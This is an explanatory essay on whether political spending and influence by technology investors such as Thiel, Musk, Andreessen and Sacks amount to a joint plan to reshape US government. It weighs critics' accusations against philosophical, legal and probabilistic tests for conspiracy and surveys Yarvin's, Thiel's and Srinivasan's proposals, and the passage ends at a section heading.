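# Technology investors in politics: do their funding and influence amount to a plan to reshape government?

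## Who are the political technology investors, and what are they accused of planning?

The technology investors in American politics made their fortunes by founding or financing technology companies, and they spend part of that money on elections, advocacy and access to officials. Their industry long leaned towards the Democratic Party. In 2016, according to a review essay in the magazine Compact, 80 per cent of technology chief executives gave to Hillary Clinton or to committees allied with her, and the industry's employees gave her $60 for every dollar they gave to Donald Trump. Between 2020 and 2024 a visible group of investors and writers, now called the tech right by commentators, moved to the right. Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg and Sundar Pichai sat near Trump at his second inauguration in January 2025. Several investors and their associates then took posts in his administration.

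Some critics argue that this money and access serve a plan to replace democratic government with rule by companies and their owners. The journalist Gil Duran and the technology-policy expert Francesca Bria have made this case at greatest length. Others see the same people's activity as lobbying, sincere reform or an alliance of convenience.

### The main people

Peter Thiel, a German-born lawyer turned investor, co-founded the payments company PayPal and the data-analytics firm Palantir, and was an early backer of Facebook. He put $15 million behind JD Vance's Senate campaign in 2022, two years before Vance became Trump's running mate. Elon Musk, whose payments start-up merged with Thiel's to form PayPal, runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX and owns the social network X. He was the first head of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the federal cost-cutting effort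 that ran from January 2025 to July 2026. *The midterm billionaire war as America's oligarchs pick sides* (Mesa, 2026) reported that Musk had spent $446 million on the 2026 midterm elections by late October.

David Sacks, formerly PayPal's chief operating officer, is a venture capitalist, a host of the *All-In* podcast and a close friend of Musk, according to Nover's *Meet David Sacks, the new White House AI czar*. He held a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home in June 2024 and later became the White House adviser on artificial intelligence and cryptocurrency. Joe Lonsdale co-founded Palantir with Thiel and others. He runs the investment firm 8VC and founded the Cicero Institute, a think tank that drafts bills for state legislatures.

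Marc Andreessen helped write an early web browser as a student. He and Ben Horowitz later founded Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture capital firms, and both endorsed Trump in July 2024. Balaji Srinivasan, who was briefly a partner at the firm, is best known for the "network state", his proposal that like-minded people gather online, buy territory together and start their own country.

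Reid Hoffman and Dustin Moskovitz are on the Democratic side. Hoffman, another former PayPal executive, co-founded LinkedIn. Mesa reports that in 2026 his money went to groups supporting anti-billionaire candidates in Texas and Kentucky. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, and has given heavily to Democratic campaigns since 2016. The business ties among these nine men cross party lines. Hoffman worked with Thiel at PayPal, and Thiel's money helped build Facebook.

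### How venture capital works, and what it needs from a state

A venture capital firm raises a fund from pension funds, university endowments and rich families. The fund usually lasts about ten years. The firm's partners use the money to buy shares in young private companies, which they can seldom sell until a larger company buys the start-up or it goes public. The partners usually take a yearly fee of around 2 per cent of the fund, plus about a fifth of any profit.

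Most start-ups fail or return little, so a fund relies on a very few successes to cover its other investments. If a fund divides $100 million equally among 25 companies, each gets $4 million. If twenty fail and four return only what the fund paid, the last investment must return 21 times its original value for the fund to break even, and 71 times for the fund to triple its money. Partners therefore look for markets in which one company can become enormous.

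The method also ties investors to one another. Several firms usually invest in the same funding round to share the risk, and some of them take seats on the company's board. If one refuses to invest in the next round, the others' shares may lose much of their value. Founders who sell a company often invest in newer founders or in their friends' funds. Duran gave some political examples in a radio interview, Fresh Air's *'The Nerd Reich' tracks the 'unmasking of Silicon Valley's true politics'* (2026). He said that Thiel and Andreessen both put money into the venture fund that Vance started in Ohio, and that both helped finance a software company founded by the anti-democratic blogger Curtis Yarvin. He also linked Thiel, Andreessen and Srinivasan to Pronomos Capital, a fund that backs new self-governing cities.

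Such investors' demands on the state largely reflect what they own. Some of their companies sell to the government. In 2025 the US Army combined 75 procurement agreements with Palantir into a single contract worth up to $10 billion, and SpaceX launches most American satellites. Artificial intelligence companies mostly want light regulation. Cryptocurrency firms have a more basic need for settled legal status, because a digital token's classification decides which agency polices it and who may trade it. When Trump created Sacks's post, Fortune's *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024) described it as a direct line to the White House for cryptocurrency advocates.

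Taxes matter to the investors personally. California's Proposition 40, on the ballot in November 2026, proposed a one-time 5 per cent tax on the net worth of billionaires resident in the state. Mesa reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin spent about $102 million to oppose it.

### The channels of influence

Federal law lets one person give a candidate up to $3,500 per election, with the primary and general elections counted separately. Since the Supreme Court decided *Citizens United* in 2010, donors who want to spend more have been able to give to super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Super PACs must publish their donors' names. Some support friendly candidates in both parties, including Fairshake, which spends on behalf of the cryptocurrency industry, and Leading the Future, which does so for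 the artificial intelligence industry.

Nonprofit organisations offer donors more privacy. A "social welfare" group may spend money on elections as long as politics is not its main purpose, and it usually does not have to name its donors publicly. It can also give to a super PAC, whose records then list the group instead of the person behind it. Charities are not allowed to support candidates, but they can fund think tanks that write policy proposals.

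Lobbying means paying people to argue a case to legislators and officials. Lobbyists must register and report every quarter who pays them, how much, and which subjects they lobby on. Venture firms once did little lobbying. By 2024, as the historian Quinn Slobodian noted in Project Syndicate, Andreessen Horowitz was spending far more on it than its rivals. The firm lobbied partly to promote companies that seek government work in defence, energy and logistics.

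An investor can also enter government part-time as a special government employee, who may serve up to 130 days a year and keep outside business interests. Sacks held this status until March 2026, when he said he had "used up" his days, according to DL News' *President Trump’s crypto czar is stepping down*. He moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which makes recommendations but cannot issue rules. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) lists him as co-chair and the first members as including Andreessen, Brin, Zuckerberg and Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle. Only one person on the list was a university scientist, which the American Institute of Physics (AIP) described as part of a striking departure from earlier councils.

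Media ownership is the least regulated channel of influence. Neither election law nor lobbying law requires an owner to report what a platform promotes. Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in 2022 and renamed it X, and Ellison is a major backer of his son David's media conglomerate.

### The accusation

Duran worked for Democratic politicians for about fifteen years, including Dianne Feinstein, Jerry Brown and Kamala Harris, before he returned to journalism in 2018. His book *The Nerd Reich* came out in August 2026. He says the title came from someone in the cryptocurrency business, who told him people there had used the phrase for years. Bria leads the team behind the Authoritarian Stack, an online map published in November 2025. It covers 245 people and organisations and $45 billion in financial flows, according to FES Future of Work's *The Authoritarian Stack* (2025). The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung,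 a foundation close to Germany's Social Democrats, funded the map.

Critics claim that the investors share an aim, have a written programme, divide the work among themselves, and are now carrying the programme out.

Duran says the investors aim to end democratic government, not just to profit as it weakens. When his interviewer on Fresh Air asked whether breaking it was itself the goal, he answered "Definitely". He spoke of a "cult of Silicon Valley billionaires" who expect technology to make democracy obsolete. In *It's all AI and bots and space travel*, he told Benson that venture capitalists were trying "to seize control of the nation". Bria, in *The Authoritarian Stack*, an essay about the map, wrote of "the remaking of sovereignty itself as a private asset class". On this view, companies would own the systems a state uses to fight, police and make payments, and would earn a return on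 them.

Duran says he drew his account of the programme from views the men have published or stated in interviews, not from secret documents. He begins with *The Sovereign Individual*, a 1997 book by James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg, which predicted that digital money and automation would break up nation states and free a wealthy "cognitive elite" from them. Duran says Thiel has credited the book as one inspiration for PayPal. He then cites a 2009 essay in which Thiel wrote that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. The essay also touched on women's votes, and after an outcry Thiel replied that he was not saying women should lose them. Duran also cites Srinivasan's network state and the blog posts of Yarvin, who wants the country run like a company under a chief executive.

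Duran mostly infers people's roles from what they did. In his account, Thiel supplies money and introductions, and Yarvin supplies the theory. Srinivasan contributed a strategy in 2023, when he proposed that a "gray tribe" of technology people join with Republicans to drive Democrats out of San Francisco. Duran says Vance brought the ideas into the White House, and Musk and Sacks acted on them from inside the government. The closest thing to a planning meeting that he mentioned on Fresh Air was Reboot, a 2024 conference in San Francisco where venture capitalists shared a stage with the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

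Bria describes a movement with Thiel, Musk, Andreessen and Sacks "at its helm", but her map explains it less by their individual roles than by a loop. The map's text, reprinted in Engage!'s *The Authoritarian Stack 2* (2025), sets out the steps. Ideology attracts investment, and investors use their money to win influence over the state. The state awards their companies contracts, the contracts pay for infrastructure that agencies come to depend on, and the profits finance more ideology. Such a loop could continue without anyone directing it, but Bria writes that the "Authoritarian Tech Right has a plan, and it is advancing with speed."

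As evidence that the plan is being carried out, Duran points mainly to DOGE. In Democracy Now!'s *The Nerd Reich* (2026), he called it an "almost perfect expression" of Yarvin's advice to purge the civil service, and he reads the cuts to foreign aid in the same way. He does not claim that Trump studied these texts, and writes that Trump may never have heard of Yarvin. He argues that the ideas reached Washington through Vance and the donors. "This is a strategy, and it's a plan," he said in KQED's *‘Nerd Reich’ Author Gil Duran on the Tech Authoritarian Movement*. Bria relies more on contracts and personnel, citing the Army's agreement with Palantir, the former employees of Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril who now hold federal posts, and Detachment 201, a programme that commissions technology executives as military officers.

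Duran says that he asked all his main subjects for interviews and that most did not reply. Yarvin declined an interview but sent him many long emails, some flattering and some insulting.

### Other readings of the same conduct

Slobodian, in Project Syndicate, calls the investors "techno-contractors", businessmen whose objections to the state fade once it starts to pay them. His example is Srinivasan, who deleted years of anti-government posts in 2017 while the first Trump administration was considering him to lead the Food and Drug Administration. The investors' defenders say that people with engineering experience could reform a slow and wasteful bureaucracy. In a related case for partnership, Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska argue in *The Technological Republic* that technology companies owe support to the state that made their rise possible, according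 to Compact's summary of the book. Other observers think the investors ally themselves temporarily with whoever holds power. The midterm elections of November 2026, which the Democrats won, were a natural test of this view. Within a week some technology leaders were planning "a dramatic shift in strategy", according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Silicon Valley’s Trump-Era Playbook Is Falling Apart* (2026). Passantino (2026) noted in *Big Tech’s Left Turn* that Meta had parted with Joel Kaplan, its link to Trump's circle, shortly before the vote, and that Karp described himself as "progressive" eight times in a single interview after it.

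## What separates influence from a plan, and a plan from a conspiracy?

Duran and Slobodian describe many of the same donations, friendships and appointments, but disagree about what connects them. The word "plan" is too vague to settle this disagreement. People can push a government in the same direction for different reasons, sometimes without any contact with each other.

### Five grades of acting alike

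Suppose a developer wants to build a block of flats, and the council receives forty letters against it. The letters alone do not show how the writers are connected. There are at least five possibilities, listed here from least to most coordinated.

- Parallel interest: people act alike because each gains separately from the same thing. Every homeowner expects the flats to lower the price of their own house, and writes without speaking to the neighbours.
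- Shared outlook: people act alike because they hold similar beliefs, without arranging anything. Some of the writers are tenants with no money at stake who think old streets should keep their look.
- Coordination: people exchange information and adjust their actions to one another, with or without a common final aim. Neighbours message each other about the date of the hearing and avoid repeating each other's points, although one wants no building at all and another would accept three storeys.
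- Joint plan: people hold a common aim, know that they share it, and divide the work of reaching it. The neighbours form a committee to stop the flats. One raises money, another finds a planning lawyer and a third talks to the local newspaper.
- Conspiracy: people keep a joint plan secret, and its ends or means are illegitimate. The committee quietly pays a surveyor to invent cracks in the foundations.

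Real groups mix these. One homeowner may fear for the price of the house, dislike modern buildings and sit on the committee. Two people in a group may have a joint plan while the rest only share their outlook, so evidence about one pair of investors does not necessarily apply to the other seven.

Influence, a plan and a conspiracy can all produce the same outward behaviour. The philosopher John Searle compared people in a park who all run to the same shelter when it rains with dancers who make the same run as part of a ballet. The people in the park perform separate acts that "happen to converge on a common goal", in Searle's words, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency*. The difference matters to the people affected because it tells them what they are dealing with. The encyclopedia's main entry (2011) gives the example of someone who has suffered a series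 of small rudenesses and wonders whether they were bad luck or a concerted effort.

### What a joint plan requires

Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford University, sets out what it takes for two people to intend something together. Each must intend that they do it together, through both their intentions and through sub-plans that are compatible. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that each knows it, knows the other knows it, and so on.

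Sub-plans mesh when they could all succeed at once. If two people intend to paint a house together, but one intends to paint it all red and the other all blue, their sub-plans do not yet mesh. The requirement about the other's intention rules out force and trickery. If one man locks another in the boot of his car and drives to New York, they have not gone there together in Bratman's sense, even if both wanted to go.

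Two people can paint a house together even if one wants a new colour and the other wants to get rid of the mildew. Mixed motives among the technology investors therefore don't rule out a joint plan. An investor who wants lower taxes and one who wants a weaker state could plan together to shrink an agency. But if the second investor's company depends on that agency's contracts, their plans for how to shrink it probably conflict.

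Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, argues that people's ability to organise their own activities over time, with some further elements, is enough for them to act together on a small scale, without a group mind. Evidence for a joint plan therefore has to concern what particular people intended and what they knew about one another, not what "Silicon Valley" wants.

*Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman, 2008) limits this account to small groups in which nobody has authority over the others. It covers a duet but not an orchestra with a conductor. The accusation involves some rough equals, such as Thiel and Andreessen, but also employers and their employees, and a president and his advisers. A superior can have a plan that subordinates carry out without sharing its aim, or even knowing it. In those cases, the useful evidence is about who gave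 which instruction.

Meeting Bratman's conditions is not sinister in itself. Political parties and trade unions routinely meet them, as did the conservative donors around Charles and David Koch when they pooled money for agreed purposes. A joint plan becomes a conspiracy only when its members hide it and its ends or means are illegitimate.

### Popper and Pigden on conspiracy as an explanation

The philosophical argument over conspiracy theories goes back to a few pages of Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Popper attacked the "conspiracy theory of society", the view that explaining a social event means finding the people who wanted it and plotted to bring it about. He thought it was a leftover of religion, with powerful men in place of Homer's gods.

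Popper accepted that people conspire, but argued that they seldom get what they planned because so many others are acting at the same time. Someone buying a house, for example, does not want prices to rise, but helps push them up by entering the market. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his view, Popper thought social science should explain unforeseen consequences like this.

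Nobody examined these pages closely for half a century. Pigden (1995) then replied in *Popper Revisited, or What Is Wrong with Conspiracy Theories?* that Popper had refuted a theory almost nobody believes. As Popper worded it, the theory holds that a plot lies behind every social event, that the plot alone explains the event, and that the event is exactly what the plotters wanted. All three claims could be false even if conspiracies were common.

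Charles Pigden defines a conspiracy neutrally as a group's secret plan to influence events partly by covert action. He thinks history is full of conspiracies, including many plots during the reign of Elizabeth I. Every coup requires a conspiracy, and some coups succeed. His best example is the English revolution of 1688, when noblemen secretly invited William of Orange to invade, William gathered an army without revealing its purpose, and James II's leading officers arranged in advance to desert him.

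Pigden also denies that failure is evidence against a plot. The early steps of a long plan may succeed before the last one goes wrong. Failed plots can also have major consequences, as when the Communist old guard tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991 and helped bring down the Soviet state. Likewise, an investor who set out to remake American government and failed would still have had a plan.

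The most useful example in Pigden's paper for this subject is George II, who hesitated publicly over who should be prime minister when he came to the British throne in 1727. Rival factions in Parliament competed for his favour by offering him a larger Civil List, the yearly grant to the royal household, and he received more than any king before him. Someone near him, probably the Queen, may have seen that delay would be profitable and arranged it. Or the King may have been unable to decide, and someone advised him to take advantage of that. He may also have hesitated with no such purpose and been lucky.

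The King gains in all three versions, so his gain doesn't show which one happened. Pigden says a historian would have to look for memoranda between the King and Queen, or for courtiers who overheard something. The same holds for an investor whose companies prosper under a friendly administration.

### When suspicion goes too far

In *Of Conspiracy Theories*, Brian Keeley (1999) looks for the point at which a conspiracy theory stops deserving belief. He defines such a theory as an explanation of an event by the secret action of a fairly small group. The theories he distrusts also contradict an official account, allege evil intentions, connect events that seem unrelated and assume closely guarded secrets. They rely mainly on what he calls errant data, meaning facts that the accepted account leaves unexplained or that would contradict it if true.

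Keeley's example is the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City. Sceptics asked why no employee of the federal firearms bureau was in the building, and why a capable terrorist would flee in a car without licence plates. A theory in which the bureau knew of the attack beforehand explains both. Keeley replies that even the best possible theory will not fit all the available data, because some of the data are false.

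Keeley does not dismiss conspiracy theories as unfalsifiable, because conspirators, unlike the neutrinos physicists study, can deliberately obstruct an investigation, as Richard Nixon did during Watergate. His objection is that when police and reporters investigate and find nothing, the believer has to say that they are in on it too. The supposed plot grows from a few agents to other agencies and then the press, until the believer has rejected every source from which anyone could learn anything. Keeley offers no formula for recognising a bad theory at the outset. He points out that Watergate and the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to Iran and sent money to Nicaraguan rebels, had all the features on his list.

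The accusation against the technology investors does fairly well on Keeley's test so far. Duran and Bria both work from public material, so neither has to assume that the press or the public record is corrupt. The accusation would start to fail the test if its supporters began to dismiss every quarrel between investors as staged and every donation to a Democrat as a disguise.

The philosopher M Dentith defends judging each conspiracy theory on its evidence. Dentith (2016) argues in *When inferring to a conspiracy might be the best explanation* that people sometimes have good grounds for believing in a conspiracy, and that claims about how unlikely conspiracies are depend on how "conspiracy" is defined. Conspiracies are everyday events if the word covers every secret joint plan, but rare almost by definition if it covers only grand and wicked plots that the authorities deny. Arguments about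 the technology investors have the same problem when one side means an agreed programme and the other thinks they mean a secret cabal.

Not all philosophers accept this. *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories* (Boudry, 2022) describes case-by-case judgment as the dominant view in the field but defends a general suspicion. Pigden took the opposite position in his later *Conspiracy Theories and the Conventional Wisdom*, arguing that a policy of never believing conspiracy theories would be a political disaster. Both positions allow for examining the evidence, but they differ over how unlikely a conspiracy claim should be considered beforehand.

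### A sociologist of power who rejects conspiracy

G. William Domhoff of the University of California, Santa Cruz, has spent his career arguing that large economic interests dominate American politics, but in *There Are No Conspiracies* he rejects the idea of a plot on five grounds.

Conspiracy theorists, he says, credit rich people with a strange desire for power when the ordinary wish for profit would explain what they do. They greatly overestimate how clever leaders are. They believe a few dozen people hold power, whereas sociologists find a leadership group of many thousands acting for a wealth-owning class of several million. They think experts with grandiose ideas steer their employers, although employers ignore or replace experts whose ideas fall outside the accepted range. They also expect illegal plans to stay secret for years, although reporters and civil liberties groups keep uncovering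 them. He adds that people have wrongly predicted the end of the constitution dozens of times.

If Domhoff is right about experts, rich men listen to a writer with extreme views, such as Yarvin, because he argues for something they already want, and they stop listening when he no longer does. That would be a reason to hesitate before treating Yarvin's essays as instructions, but it would also mean that the rich men have aims of their own.

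Other parts of Domhoff's essay are less convincing. The failed predictions he has in mind were mostly about secret Communists and world government, so they are a poor guide to a claim that starts from what people have published under their own names. His conclusion that no conspiracy theory is credible "on any issue" also fits poorly with his own account of Iran-Contra. He argues that no "shadow government" was at work because top officials authorised the scheme. It was still a conspiracy by Pigden's definition, and the two men seem to disagree mainly about what the word means.

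Domhoff's alternative still holds. For him, the rich get their way on matters such as taxes and labour unions because no rival network in American history grew strong enough to stop them. They work through visible posts in companies, policy groups and government. Much of that is coordination, and some of it surely involves joint plans, but none of it has to be secret.

### How antitrust courts infer an agreement

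American competition law faces a similar problem. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids companies from agreeing to restrain trade, but not from behaving alike. For example, the owners of two petrol stations may match each other's prices by reading the sign across the road, but they commit a crime if they agree on the price.

The best-known modern ruling is the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*. The regional telephone companies had stayed out of one another's territories after Congress opened local service to competition, and customers sued them for conspiring to do so. The head of one company had said that moving into a neighbour's territory "might be a good way to turn a quick dollar" but would not be right. The Court dismissed the complaint by seven votes to two, reasoning that each company was a former monopolist with its own reasons to stay out and could expect its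 neighbours to do the same. Customers who allege an agreement must plead facts that make one plausible, and similar behaviour plus a bare claim of conspiracy is not enough.

*Twombly* sets the standard for starting a lawsuit. To win without direct proof of an agreement, plaintiffs need "plus factors", circumstances that make an agreement more likely than separate decisions. The main ones are a motive to agree, signs of communication, and conduct that would have hurt a company if it had acted alone.

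In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), for example, the manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, demanding among other things that they make competing cinemas charge at least 25 cents a ticket. Each letter named all eight recipients. A distributor that complied alone risked losing business to the others, but the risk would be smaller if all complied. The distributors complied, and the Court inferred an agreement although no witness had described one.

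Only the method of inference carries over to politics. Joint political action is lawful even when it is ugly. In the 1950s a group of railroads paid for a publicity campaign against the trucking industry and ran it partly through groups that appeared independent. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that the Sherman Act did not apply, because companies may combine to seek laws that suit them. So proof that technology investors had a joint plan would not by itself show that they did anything wrong.

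### Five tests for a political plan

With that caution, the courts' approach suggests that the strongest sign of a joint plan would be an investor acting against his separate interest. This sign is harder to interpret in politics than in business, because people also spend money on their beliefs. A donor who backs a candidate at his own company's expense is probably not just pursuing a business interest that other investors happen to share, but a shared outlook would still explain his choice. A joint plan becomes likely when the sacrifice makes sense only if others do their part, for example if a venture firm gave up a profitable contract so that an ally could take it.

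A division of labour can be mistaken for a plan. Almost any successful movement seems in hindsight to have had the kind of roles that Duran assigns, because its writers promote it and its rich supporters give money. Better evidence of a plan would be someone leaving a task alone because a colleague was already doing it, or taking one on because the others asked.

Members of a cartel have to punish those who cheat, or the cartel collapses. The political equivalent is an investor withdrawing money or access from an ally who departs from the group's position, even though doing so hurts his own interests. If people can support opposing candidates and still join their old friends in the next funding round, any agreement between them is loose.

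A book or blog post is evidence of what its writer believed at the time. A document that named an aim, assigned tasks and reached the people concerned would be far stronger evidence of a plan. Messages fall somewhere between the two. The investors' private group chats show that they were in contact, and whether they show anything more depends on what people wrote in them.

Finally, a critic who believes there is a plan should be able to make forecasts that would be surprising if there were none. These should name the agency, the method and the order of events. A correct forecast that rich donors' friends will get government jobs is almost no evidence of a plan, since that happens under most presidents. The critic must publish the forecasts beforehand and count both hits and misses. For example, people committed to a common aim would be expected to keep funding it after the Democratic victory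 in November 2026, even when it brings them trouble in Washington.

### Putting numbers on the evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes it clearer how much each finding is worth. In its simplest form:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × (chance of the evidence if there is a plan ÷ chance of it if there is none)

All the numbers that follow are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and a reader who prefers others can put them in.

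Suppose there is initially a 10 per cent probability that the investors have a joint plan, which is odds of 1 to 9. Several of their associates then receive government posts. Assume the chance of that is 0.9 if there is a plan and 0.6 if there is none, because presidents often appoint their donors' friends anyway. The appointments then multiply the odds by 1.5, to 1 to 6. They fit the theory of a plan very well, but they raise its probability only to about 14 per cent because they fit the alternative nearly as well.

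Members of the group also quarrel in public. People carrying out a plan together have reasons to keep their disputes private, so we might put the chance of public feuds at 0.2 with a plan and 0.6 without one. That ratio of one third lowers the odds of a plan to 1 to 18, a probability of about 5 per cent.

A document that assigned roles would be strong evidence of a plan. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that such a document would come to light if a plan existed, and a 0.3 per cent chance that a convincing one would turn up if there were no plan. Finding one would multiply the odds of a plan by 100, raising a 5 per cent probability to about 84 per cent.

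The result also depends on the starting probability. Someone who initially thought a plan was 50 per cent likely would end at 33 per cent after considering the same appointments and feuds. Dentith's point about definitions matters in practice because joint plans among a few rich friends are fairly common, unlike conspiracies to end democracy, so the two claims should not start at the same probability.

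The most common mistake with this kind of reasoning is to count correlated evidence twice. A critic who wrongly treats ten appointments as independent could multiply the odds of a plan by 1.5 ten times and arrive at a probability of about 86 per cent. The appointments are correlated because a president who trusts one investor hires him, and the investor recommends people he knows. Once the first appointment has happened, the second is likely whether or not there is a plan. If its probability is, say, 0.95 with a plan and 0.9 without one, the second appointment raises the probability of a plan from 14.3 per cent to 15.0.

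Maps of connections can also count the same evidence more than once. One shared funding round can produce a dozen links between the same few people. Defenders of the investors can overcount evidence of division in the same way, by treating twenty news reports of one quarrel as twenty quarrels.

### Would someone have talked?

A popular objection to any alleged conspiracy is that somebody would have given it away by now. The physicist David Robert Grimes turned this into a formula. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumes that each of N people who know a secret has the same small chance p of revealing it in any year, by accident or on purpose, and that one leak is enough. For a group of constant size, the chance that the secret is out after t years is:

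L = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the N people leaks in a given year. The rest of the formula adds up that risk over time. Grimes soon corrected his treatment of groups that grow or shrink, but the results for groups of constant size stand (Grimes 2016, *Correction*). He used the constant-size formula again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes 2021).

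Grimes estimated p from three secrets that were eventually exposed. Edward Snowden revealed the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme after about six years. By Grimes's count, the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, stayed secret for 25 years, and a scandal over unsound forensic work at the FBI stayed secret for six. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached 50% by the time each story broke, and calculated p from that. PRISM gave the lowest leak rate, about 4 in a million per person per year, and the FBI case gave the highest, about 245 in a million.

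If 300 people share a secret for five years, the chance that it gets out is 0.6 per cent at the lowest rate and 30 per cent at the highest. Grimes designed the model to discredit stories such as a faked moon landing, for which he assumed 411,000 participants and the model predicts exposure within four years. But it also predicts that small groups can probably keep a secret. At the lowest rate, about 2,500 people could do so for five years with less than a 5 per cent risk of exposure.

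So the absence of leaks is only weak evidence against a plan among the technology investors. In the illustrative calculation above, the probability of a plan was 5.3 per cent after accounting for the feuds. Five years without a leak from 300 people would lower it to 5.2 per cent at the lowest leak rate and 3.7 per cent at the highest. If only a core of ten or twenty people were involved, the silence would be even weaker evidence.

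The leak rates themselves are also open to doubt. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes could only study secrets that came out, so his sample left out the best-kept ones. Grimes concedes that this might bias his rates upwards, but he thinks his other assumptions more than offset it. The main one is his headcount, which for PRISM was the agency's entire staff of 30,000. A headcount that large lowers the estimated leak rate per person. Nobody outside the agency knows how many people knew the secret, but if only 300 did, the same method would give a leak rate a hundred times higher, and a 44 per cent chance that the group of 300 would be exposed within five years.

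Kurtis Hagen also objects to how Grimes dates the Tuskegee deception. Grimes counts from 1947, when doctors could have cured the men with penicillin, although officials had been deceiving them since 1932. Counting all forty years of successful deception would push the leak rate below the one Grimes presents as the best case for conspirators. The Tuskegee study is an odd example of a secret in any case, since its researchers published their results in medical journals.

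A leak does not always end a secret, either. Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, described the company's cooperation with the National Security Agency in 2006, seven years before Snowden. Newspapers reported it and Congress took an interest, but little changed because Klein could not prove as much as Snowden later did. Hagen also cites the philosopher David Coady, who notes that many conspirators need secrecy only until they have what they want. A group that aimed to change government within a single presidential term could succeed even if it were found out afterwards.

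The argument from silence applies only to people who are hiding something, and Duran builds his case largely on what the men have said in public. If investors pursued a plan openly, there would be no secret to leak. We would have to judge whether they had such a plan from what they wrote, paid for and arranged.

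## What have these investors and the writers they read proposed for government?

Critics treat a group of texts from 2007 to 2023 as the investors' programme. They were written for different readers, including blog followers, libertarian activists and start-up founders, and few set out steps that anyone could follow. Curtis Yarvin wrote the earliest text and later the most detailed.

### Company states and ways out, 2007–2013

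Yarvin, a software engineer, started the blog Unqualified Reservations in 2007 under the name Mencius Moldbug. Neoreaction, the school of thought that grew around it, holds that democracy has failed and that a chief executive should run the state like a company. Yarvin called his design neocameralism, after the administrative methods of Frederick the Great's Prussia. A joint-stock company would own the country. Its shareholders would elect an executive with total power over the territory and could dismiss him, while residents would have no vote.

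Yarvin expected the profit motive to protect residents. He reasoned that a well-run territory would attract people and business and so raise its owners' income, which meant shareholders would want an executive who kept the streets safe and the taxes bearable. To stop the executive from turning the army on the shareholders, he suggested weapons that fire only with codes the shareholders control. In 2008 he added the "patchwork", a world of thousands of small company states where anyone who disliked one could move to another.

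Yarvin's design depends heavily on residents being free to leave. Owners can also profit from people who cannot leave, as mining companies did when they paid workers in tokens that only the company shop accepted. To leave, residents would need enough money and a neighbouring state willing to admit them.

Yarvin also argued that the universities and leading newspapers, which he called "the Cathedral", already held power and set the limits of respectable opinion. Pogue (2022), in *Inside the New Right, Where Peter Thiel Is Placing His Biggest Bets*, explains that in this theory nobody directs the Cathedral, and hardly anyone inside it believes it is a system. According to the theory, journalists and academics think alike because the same opinions win them attention and better jobs. The investors' defenders explain the investors' power in much the same way, by shared outlook and parallel interests.

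In *The Education of a Libertarian* (Cato Unbound, 2009), Thiel told fellow libertarians that freedom and democracy are incompatible and argued about where they should spend their effort. He wrote that governments had answered the financial crisis with more debt and intervention, and that most voters disliked capitalism. He had concluded that trying to educate them was "a fool's errand", and he wanted to escape "not via politics but beyond it". He considered three ways out: the internet, outer space and floating settlements at sea. PayPal had already set out to create an online currency that no government controlled. He expected no free societies in space before 2050. He thought sea settlements were more realistic than space travel, and he supported Patri Friedman, who was trying to build them.

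Thiel shows little respect for majorities in the essay, referring to an "unthinking demos". But he tells his readers to get away from the majority, and proposes no way to overrule it or change American government. In a note added after the outcry over his remarks on women's votes, he wrote that he had "little hope that voting will make things better" and recommended peaceful projects outside politics. By 2017 he had also become less enthusiastic about sea settlements, and told the New York Times that the engineering was not yet feasible.

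Yarvin's best-known slogan is RAGE, which stands for Retire All Government Employees. He proposed it at a small conference in 2012, in a talk about "rebooting" the American government. He meant "retire" fairly literally. The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin’s Cranky Yearnings* quotes an earlier post in which he guessed that nine in ten civil servants would accept an offer to leave on full pay. In the 2012 talk he also told Americans to get over their "dictator phobia". According to Pogue, he now shies away from the word "dictator" and says a monarchy would have to be "a monarchy of everyone".

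Srinivasan spoke to would-be founders in 2013 at the start-up investor Y Combinator's Startup School. He used the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between two responses to a failing organisation, "voice" (complaining or voting) and "exit" (leaving). Reason's *Tech Should Make It Easier To Escape Government Control* reported his conclusion that technologists should argue back against their critics but must be ready to leave.

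In the speech transcribed as *Silicon Valley's Ultimate Exit Lyrics*, Balaji Srinivasan argued that Google's founders could not have reformed Microsoft by joining it as its newest employees, so they started a rival. He said the United States had become "the Microsoft of nations" and wanted technologists to build "an opt-in society, ultimately outside the US, run by technology". He thought people could leave by degrees, from reading Reddit instead of watching television to buying an island. He ruled out fighting the government because it has aircraft carriers, and said people who liked the existing system could keep it.

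Srinivasan's practical suggestions were modest compared with the speech's title. He asked the audience to write software that would make it easier to move between cities or give middle-class people the tax shelters the rich already use. The Seasteading Institute, which works on sea settlements, recognised the idea as its own, telling readers in *Balaji Srinivasan on Silicon Valley's Ultimate Exit* that the speech "should sound familiar".

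### Rebuilding and capturing the state, 2020–2022

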